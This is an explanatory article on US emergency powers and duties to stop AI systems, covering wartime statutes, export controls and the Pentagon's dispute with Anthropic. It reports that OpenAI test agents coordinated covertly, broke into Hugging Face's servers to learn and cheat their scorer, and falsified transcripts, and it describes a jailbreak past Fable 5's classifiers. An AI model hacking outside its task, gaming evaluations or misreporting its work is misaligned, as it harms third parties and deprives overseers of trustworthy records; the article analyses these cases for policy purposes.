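# Emergency powers and duties for AI developers to prevent AI-enabled harm

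## Emergency powers, emergency duties and the dangers they are meant to stop

Emergency powers over artificial intelligence legally authorize an official or a court to order that an AI system be restricted or stopped immediately, with review afterwards. Emergency duties require AI companies to act in a dangerous situation without waiting for an order, whether by containing the system, reporting the danger to the government, warning people at risk or keeping a working means of stopping. Railways, chemical plants and airlines have operated under both kinds of rules for decades, but AI companies mostly have not. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

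### Who controls a model

A developer is the company that trains an AI model. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Inference is running the model to produce answers or actions. A deployer is a company or public body that puts a model to use, often through another company's service. For example, a bank is a deployer if its customer assistant sends every question to a developer's servers. Most of the laws and bills in this field concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators usually define by how much computing power or money was used to train them.

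An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools such as a browser, program code or accounts. Perez distinguishes between the model, which only emits a request, such as to send an email, and the separate program that has access to the account and executes the request. That program is conventional software, so someone can stop the agent by revoking the program's passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces.

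How much a developer can do in an emergency depends on where the model's weights are stored. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users reach the model over the internet. The developer can therefore refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off for everyone. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can withdraw the download but cannot switch off copies people have already made.

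Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, ran into this difference in July 2026 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first sent the records of the attack to hosted commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then did the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines, where no provider could block the requests. An attacker could avoid providers' filters in the same way.

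### Four kinds of imminent danger

The situations that might justify emergency action differ more than the word "emergency" suggests. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to shoot a colleague. The danger comes from the user, and the model may be working as its developer intended. Switching the model off for everybody would leave the user free to act. Closing the user's account might help a little, and calling the police or warning the colleague might help a great deal. The hard part is judging from a private conversation whether the user means it.

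A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. If someone finds prompts that make a model useful for attacking hospitals' computers, closing that person's account will not stop others from using the prompts once they are on a public forum. The developer has to repair the safeguard, and until then it may have to restrict the dangerous capability or withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew two models after a US export-control order in June 2026 and brought them back after a repair.

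Stopping an AI agent that acts outside its instructions means stopping a running process, or thousands of them. If the agent is also hard to correct or halt, the situation is usually called loss of control. Speed matters more with an agent acting outside its instructions than with a jailbreak, and halting the agent may not end the problem, because it can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent to other systems.

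Any power aimed at the developer works least well when dangerous weights have leaked. The developer can switch the model off only on its own servers, and the filters it runs alongside the model are not copied with the weights. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* points out that the copies may be beyond any single actor's reach before a government uses its authority. The remaining options are to slow the spread, ask cloud companies not to run the model, and warn the likely targets.

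A shutdown order, meaning a binding instruction to stop running a model or system temporarily or permanently, therefore suits some of these dangers much better than others. It suits a runaway agent on the developer's own servers, and may suit a jailbreak that has no quick fix. An order to the developer would do very little against a violent user or a leaked copy.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

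OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face without any person directing them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. On 8 July it began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of what happened. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging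 Face to try to cheat on their test, and in particular to learn how its automated scorer worked.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, most of it over a weekend. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it went from the first code on a single Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected it with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, then closed the points of entry, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI's first public statement (2026), of 21 July, credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity. That credit is fair, but Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents' runs had already ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified, and that the attack was yielding little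 of use for cheating. Those two factors alone considerably reduced activity against Hugging Face.

Finding the source of the attack took longer than the attack itself. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the agents. It suspected a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but the attack came mainly from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing, with some involvement of a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not know this either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

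Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. This linked the two cases, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the agents first ran code on its servers. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), and the dates are consistent with that account.

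### Perez's four questions

The simplest stopping device that Perez considers is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can see that a rider is in trouble, and anyone may press the button, which takes no expertise. Yet when an escalator trapped a man at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed it. Perez draws four questions from this and harder cases, which apply to any power to stop: what it is possible to stop ("technical affordances"), who may order the stop ("interruption authority"), what evidence justifies it ("epistemic triggers"), and whose knowledge counts ("epistemic standing"). For the July incident, the answers to all four are uncomfortable.

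Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but could not shut them down, because they were running on OpenAI's machines. Agents in OpenAI's tests went on attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. Only OpenAI could stop the activity, and it did so in stages. According to OpenAI, it blocked the test on 20 July, had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights by 23 July, and ended all training and inference of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had found in the meantime. A widely used model would be harder to stop, since OpenAI was dealing with its own unreleased model, which no customers depended on, and faced no legal obstacle.

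Each company acted as the owner of its own machines, and no official ordered anything. Probably no official could have, since according to Perez no American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill with a draft dated 13 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security direct a response after a serious incident, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*. But officials would still need to know which company to order, and before 20 July nobody knew that it was OpenAI.

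In law, a trigger is the event or finding that must come before an emergency power or duty applies. OpenAI had several possible triggers well before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, where they found agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the service offline, but the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response did not understand what the message board meant.

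A test of hacking ability should be expected to produce signs of hacking, and a rule that required a stop at every such sign would make the tests impossible. Still, the evidence for a stop existed two weeks before the harm, and the people with authority to act judged it insufficient. The evidence can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small, and where the agents' reasoning revealed a purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. An official who relied on the same transcripts would have the same problem.

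Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but could not identify the model, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know there was a victim. They made the connection only because they voluntarily compared credentials. Public authorities had no assured way to obtain this information. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds of existing state laws. The investigators from METR and Redwood worked by agreement with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their account. No one used legal compulsion until late August, when Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena,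 as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Older industries have dealt with the problem that the person who sees a danger may lack the authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Perez finds that AI laws, by contrast, rely almost entirely on what the regulated company knows.

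### Ordinary regulation and emergency orders

Ordinary regulation works through general rules. An agency typically publishes a draft, takes comments and revises it, and companies learn what the law requires before they act. The process is slow by design. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to constrain dangerous AI, identifies the limits on agency rulemaking as the largest obstacle to requiring developers to get government approval.

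An emergency order applies to a particular company, product or activity and takes effect immediately, with a thorough examination to follow. Perez compares American laws that grant this power to different degrees. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded two Boeing 737 models by emergency order in March 2019.

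Even a quick court hearing looks slow compared with an intrusion that spread across a company's servers in less than 13 hours. But acting fast means acting on poor information. On 16 July the victim itself suspected a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one, and an order based on that suspicion would have gone to the wrong company. The risk of such mistakes is the main reason to review emergency orders promptly and let them lapse. Perez would have each order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, and set out the conditions for starting again.

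An emergency order also depends on earlier preparation, since a company cannot obey an order to stop if it never built the means to do so. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results will call for a stronger response, and what security measures will follow. They would then repeat the tests at set intervals to detect an emergency as it develops. An emergency duty could make such a plan binding, but the July incident exposes a weakness in it. OpenAI's agents escaped during this sort of test, and the model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty that began at release would not have covered it.

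## Wartime and emergency statutes the US president could use

With no AI-specific law, a president who wanted to stop a running AI system would have to use an older statute. Congress wrote the main options to mobilize factories, sanction foreign powers and control radio stations in wartime. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), ranks these statutes by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing frontier models.

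A test case shows how these statutes differ. Suppose that Americans in the United States are using an American company's model, hosted on American servers, to break into American hospitals' computers. The model's safeguards are not stopping the attack, and the company will not restrict the model.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The president can use its main powers without declaring an emergency, and need only judge that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has widened the definition of national defense several times. According to LawAI, official guidance on the Act's powers to direct industry now covers cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, so an attack on hospitals would probably qualify.

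Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its powers to compel companies. The government can require a company to fill its order before those of other customers. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this power well established. An AI company under a priority order would have to serve the government first, with the same product that everyone else gets. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production.

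LawAI describes two ways the government could use allocation powers to try to stop the development of a dangerous AI model. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or it could order companies that did not meet them to prioritize work other than developing dangerous models. LawAI considers either use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

The allocation power has rarely been used. LawAI finds no use of it since the Cold War, whereas Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did rely on it in April 2020, when it barred companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The power can therefore be used to forbid a transaction, but the agency did so to keep scarce supplies available at home. A government that wanted to stop a model would be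 trying to make it unavailable to everybody, which is hard to reconcile with a statute about production. LawAI found critics' similar objection to reporting requirements "legally dubious", but those requirements would not stop a model from running.

In AI, the government has used the Act to require reporting. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 appears to have relied on it to require continuing reports from companies developing frontier models. The companies had to describe their training runs and the security around them, state who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and share the results of red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. By the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department was demanding these reports.

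This was an unusual use of section 705, which Commerce had mostly relied on for one-off surveys of defense-related industries. It had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When LawAI wrote, no company had sued over the new requirement, so no court had ruled on whether the Act authorized it. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

In the hospital case, the government could use section 705 to obtain the company's records of the attack, which might identify the attackers and their other targets. A priority order could give the hospitals' defenders priority access to the same model. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so rival developers could agree to restrict a dangerous capability together. But the developers would have to consent, and none of these provisions clearly allows an official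 to order the company to shut the model down.

The Act's main powers also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the expiry date as 30 September 2026. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap law that extended various expiring programs and generally runs to 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). An August draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Act. The Act was evidently still in force on 22 October, when Trump invoked it to finance oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, 2026). If its extension follows the general date, the main powers will expire on 11 December unless Congress acts again.

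A House committee has voted 41 to 0 to approve a revision of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes changes that include more money for industrial assistance, support for mineral production and a definition of national defense that emphasizes public health. Like the oil order, these changes are meant to increase production.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

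The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual legal basis for American sanctions. By LawAI's count, presidents had relied on it solely or mainly in 65 of the 71 national emergencies since 1976. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national.

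Within those limits, a president can use IEEPA to block transactions. LawAI suggests that a president could let American companies sell AI services abroad only after a safety evaluation, or set security conditions for foreign companies that sell models in the United States. Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA more modestly. It relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, and directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would also have required those companies to report foreign transactions that could help train a model useful for malicious hacking.

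IEEPA exempts personal communications, information and "informational materials". LawAI considers it unsettled whether model weights fall within the exemption. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because they probably covered exempt material. An AI company could argue that the text its model sends to users is at least as clearly information as a TikTok video, but the argument is weaker for weights because people cannot read them.

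Courts have also become less willing to find new powers in the statute. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had imposed under IEEPA. Rozenshtein links the decision to the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical of officials who claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. A general power to switch off AI models would invite the same skepticism.

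The hospital case fails both parts of IEEPA's test because the threat does not come from abroad and no transaction involves a foreigner. If investigators found that the attackers worked for a foreign government, the president could freeze their assets and forbid the company to serve them. But he would need that finding first, and tracing the source could take longer than the attack, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

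### Executive Order 13873

Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 to keep hostile foreign powers out of the supply chain for information and communications technology. The order rests on IEEPA and has the same exemptions. It declared its own emergency, which the president must renew each year, so officials do not need a new declaration for each case. The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it after finding that it involves technology from a supplier that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

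Commerce can use this power to remove software from the American market. In June 2024 it used the power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, banning new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September. Customers had more than three months to switch, which is sensible when the worry is possible future sabotage but far too slow for an attack in progress.

The order fits a hosted AI model from a Chinese company. Commerce could bar that company from serving American customers, and might bar American cloud companies from offering its models. Commerce could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded. It also could not use the order in the hospital case, because the developer is American and no foreign adversary controls it.

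### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president control over communications in war or emergency. Section 606(c) lets the president close radio stations, or have the government take them over, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or a national emergency, if he considers it necessary for national security or defense. The same powers cover any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added the language about devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy aircraft could find their targets by following American transmitters.

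Section 606(c) requires neither a foreign threat nor a government purchase, so it is the only one of the four powers that might fit the hospital case directly. LawAI explains how a lawyer could argue that most data centers count as "devices", since computers and servers emit radiation in the relevant range and some of them run AI systems that can help with navigation. The argument is weakest on navigation, because Congress was thinking of a transmitter whose signal guides a pilot, which is very different from a server that can answer questions about routes. LawAI doubts that courts would accept the argument and notes that any such use of the power would be completely unprecedented.

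Even if a court did accept it, the president would be closing machines rather than the model itself. A large data center serves thousands of customers, possibly including the hospitals under attack, and the developer could move the model to another site unless the order covered every site. Section 606(d) gives similar powers over facilities for communication by wire, which is closer to how the internet works. But those powers apply only in a state or threat of war, and a criminal attack by American residents would not normally meet that condition.

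### Two views of what the statutes allow

LawAI ranks the DPA first, followed by export controls, which the government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026. The other three powers it considers particularly promising are IEEPA, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers. It considers Section 606(c) less promising, along with reviews of foreign investment and the laws on nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

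These rankings largely reflect how likely LawAI thought the government was to use each power. When it wrote, the DPA and IEEPA were already supporting parts of Biden's order, and no one had tried using section 606(c) on a computer. LawAI did not estimate how any of these powers would fare in court. It was also looking for ways to track and license models over months or years, so a high ranking is weak evidence that a power could stop a model within hours. Even for licensing, its short answer was that existing law could not support a complete system.

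After reports that the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined in *Kicking the Tires* whether the president could force developers to submit their models for government vetting. They concluded that he probably could not. Courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched readings of IEEPA and the Communications Act that he would need. The DPA would also be an unlikely basis, because Title I is about contracts, Title III is about financial incentives, and Title VII is mostly about administering the rest.

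The two analyses agree about section 606. They disagree less about IEEPA than they seem to, because LawAI's proposals for it apply only to cross-border dealings, while Ball and Frazier reject using it to review American companies in general. They do disagree about section 705. LawAI reads it as a broad power to collect information and finds the main public objections to the 2023 reporting rule weak. Ball and Frazier think the section exists to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war and similar emergencies, and that handing over a model does not fit that purpose.

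The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of demand in mind. LawAI's reading is persuasive for test results, since a company that reports them is supplying information in the ordinary sense. Requiring a company to give officials the model itself to test is a larger demand, and Ball and Frazier have the better argument there. Under either reading, section 705 does not authorize the president to stop any activity.

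Ball and Frazier instead propose voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for two or three weeks before release. They also point to an emergency provision in the Homeland Security Act that would fit the hospital case well. It lets officials draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund if they find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", and it does not require a foreign attacker. The fund pays for help such as malware analysis, threat hunting and network protection. This could strengthen the hospitals' defenses, but it would not stop the model from helping the attackers.

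### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to testing the DPA's powers of compulsion on an AI company in February 2026, though its aim was to obtain a model rather than to stop one. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that did not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that officials were threatening to either invoke the DPA or label the company a supply-chain risk.

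Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished two demands the government might have made under the DPA. The first was for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it was a product it did not sell to anyone. By default, the regulations let a company refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein considered the question open, though he thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

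The government might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model itself, which looks much more like ordering a new product. Rozenshtein compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, since the statute the FBI used gave no express power to compel production. But forced retraining would raise an unsettled First Amendment question, because a company's choices about how its model behaves may count as protected expression.

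In an emergency, an order to retrain a jailbroken model so that it refuses to help attackers could raise the same difficulty. It would also demand new work from the developer, even though its purpose would be the opposite of Hegseth's. An order to switch the model off would avoid this problem because it demands no new product, but the government would have to explain how an order to provide nothing counts as accepting or prioritizing a contract, or allocating a service.

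An order might still work before a court ruled on it. Disobeying a DPA order carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Getting one can take days, and an attack might be over by then. He also observed that the threat of an order alone can change a company's behavior. In the hospital case, an official might get the model restricted by threatening to use the DPA, even if a formal order would later fail.

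By the 27 February deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat, as Lawfare reported, and chosen the supply-chain label, so Hegseth never had to defend a DPA order. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and the government barred defense contractors from any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. Anthropic was still to serve the military for a transition period of up to six months. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

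The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March in separate courts. One statute, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the designation under that statute on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal.

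The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has its own emergency procedure. Hegseth determined that the risk was significant, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend this designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict.

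On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The statute behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

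Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the full court had reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive. Until then, the designation under the second statute remains in force.

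The majority's reasoning creates a problem for emergency duties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. A developer needs to be able to send updates to repair a safeguard or disable a dangerous capability. If the ruling survives, keeping that ability for a model sold to the Pentagon could give the Pentagon a reason to exclude the developer.

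The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but neither designation switched Claude off. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. Under the same statute, the Pentagon could stop its own use of the model from the hospital case within days, but the attackers would keep access because they are not Pentagon contractors.

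## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models within hours, something no president had done with the statutes above. Congress wrote export control law to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals, and the order applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American.

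### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company that exports something without a required license breaks the law.

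Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company exports an item when it sends the item out of the country, and also when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an American company that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its California office exports them to China. The rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

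BIS usually controls a class of items by adding it to a published list. It can move much faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment or publication. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025.

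Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that such a letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). Under the military-intelligence rule that Commerce later cited against Anthropic, officials review license applications with a presumption of denial, so a license requirement is close to a ban.

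### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public and used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

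Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the classifiers, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a license to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

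HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That evening it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all users, and wanted this result. Nobody has published proof of what officials intended, but one told Axios that the administration had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. This suggests that officials were concerned about the release itself, and that foreign access gave Commerce the legal means to act on that concern.

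The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

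Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

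In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign staff from the models might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix them. Lutnick removed that restriction for Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

The order worked quickly as an emergency stop, but it cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality from its records. In the earlier case of American attackers breaking into American hospitals' computers, a developer that could verify nationality would cut off foreigners and leave the attackers with access. Developers may soon be able to do this. HSF Kramer found that Anthropic had since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. Export controls will become less useful against dangers inside the United States as companies get better at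 identifying their users' nationality.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The government has not published its evidence, so its account comes mainly from current and former officials. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

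The official who spoke to Axios gave a different reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. Kessler gave a third in July, when a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing unit, was responsible for such assessments.

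The two reasons given for the order imply different conditions for ending it. Repairing Fable 5 should have been enough if the problem was a faulty safeguard, but not if the problem was that government networks weren't ready. Lutnick lifted the controls after the repair, which fits Sacks' account better. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick explained the decision only by saying that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

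Anthropic considered the finding minor from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

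Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it concluded that the technique had bypassed the block only for requests within this margin.

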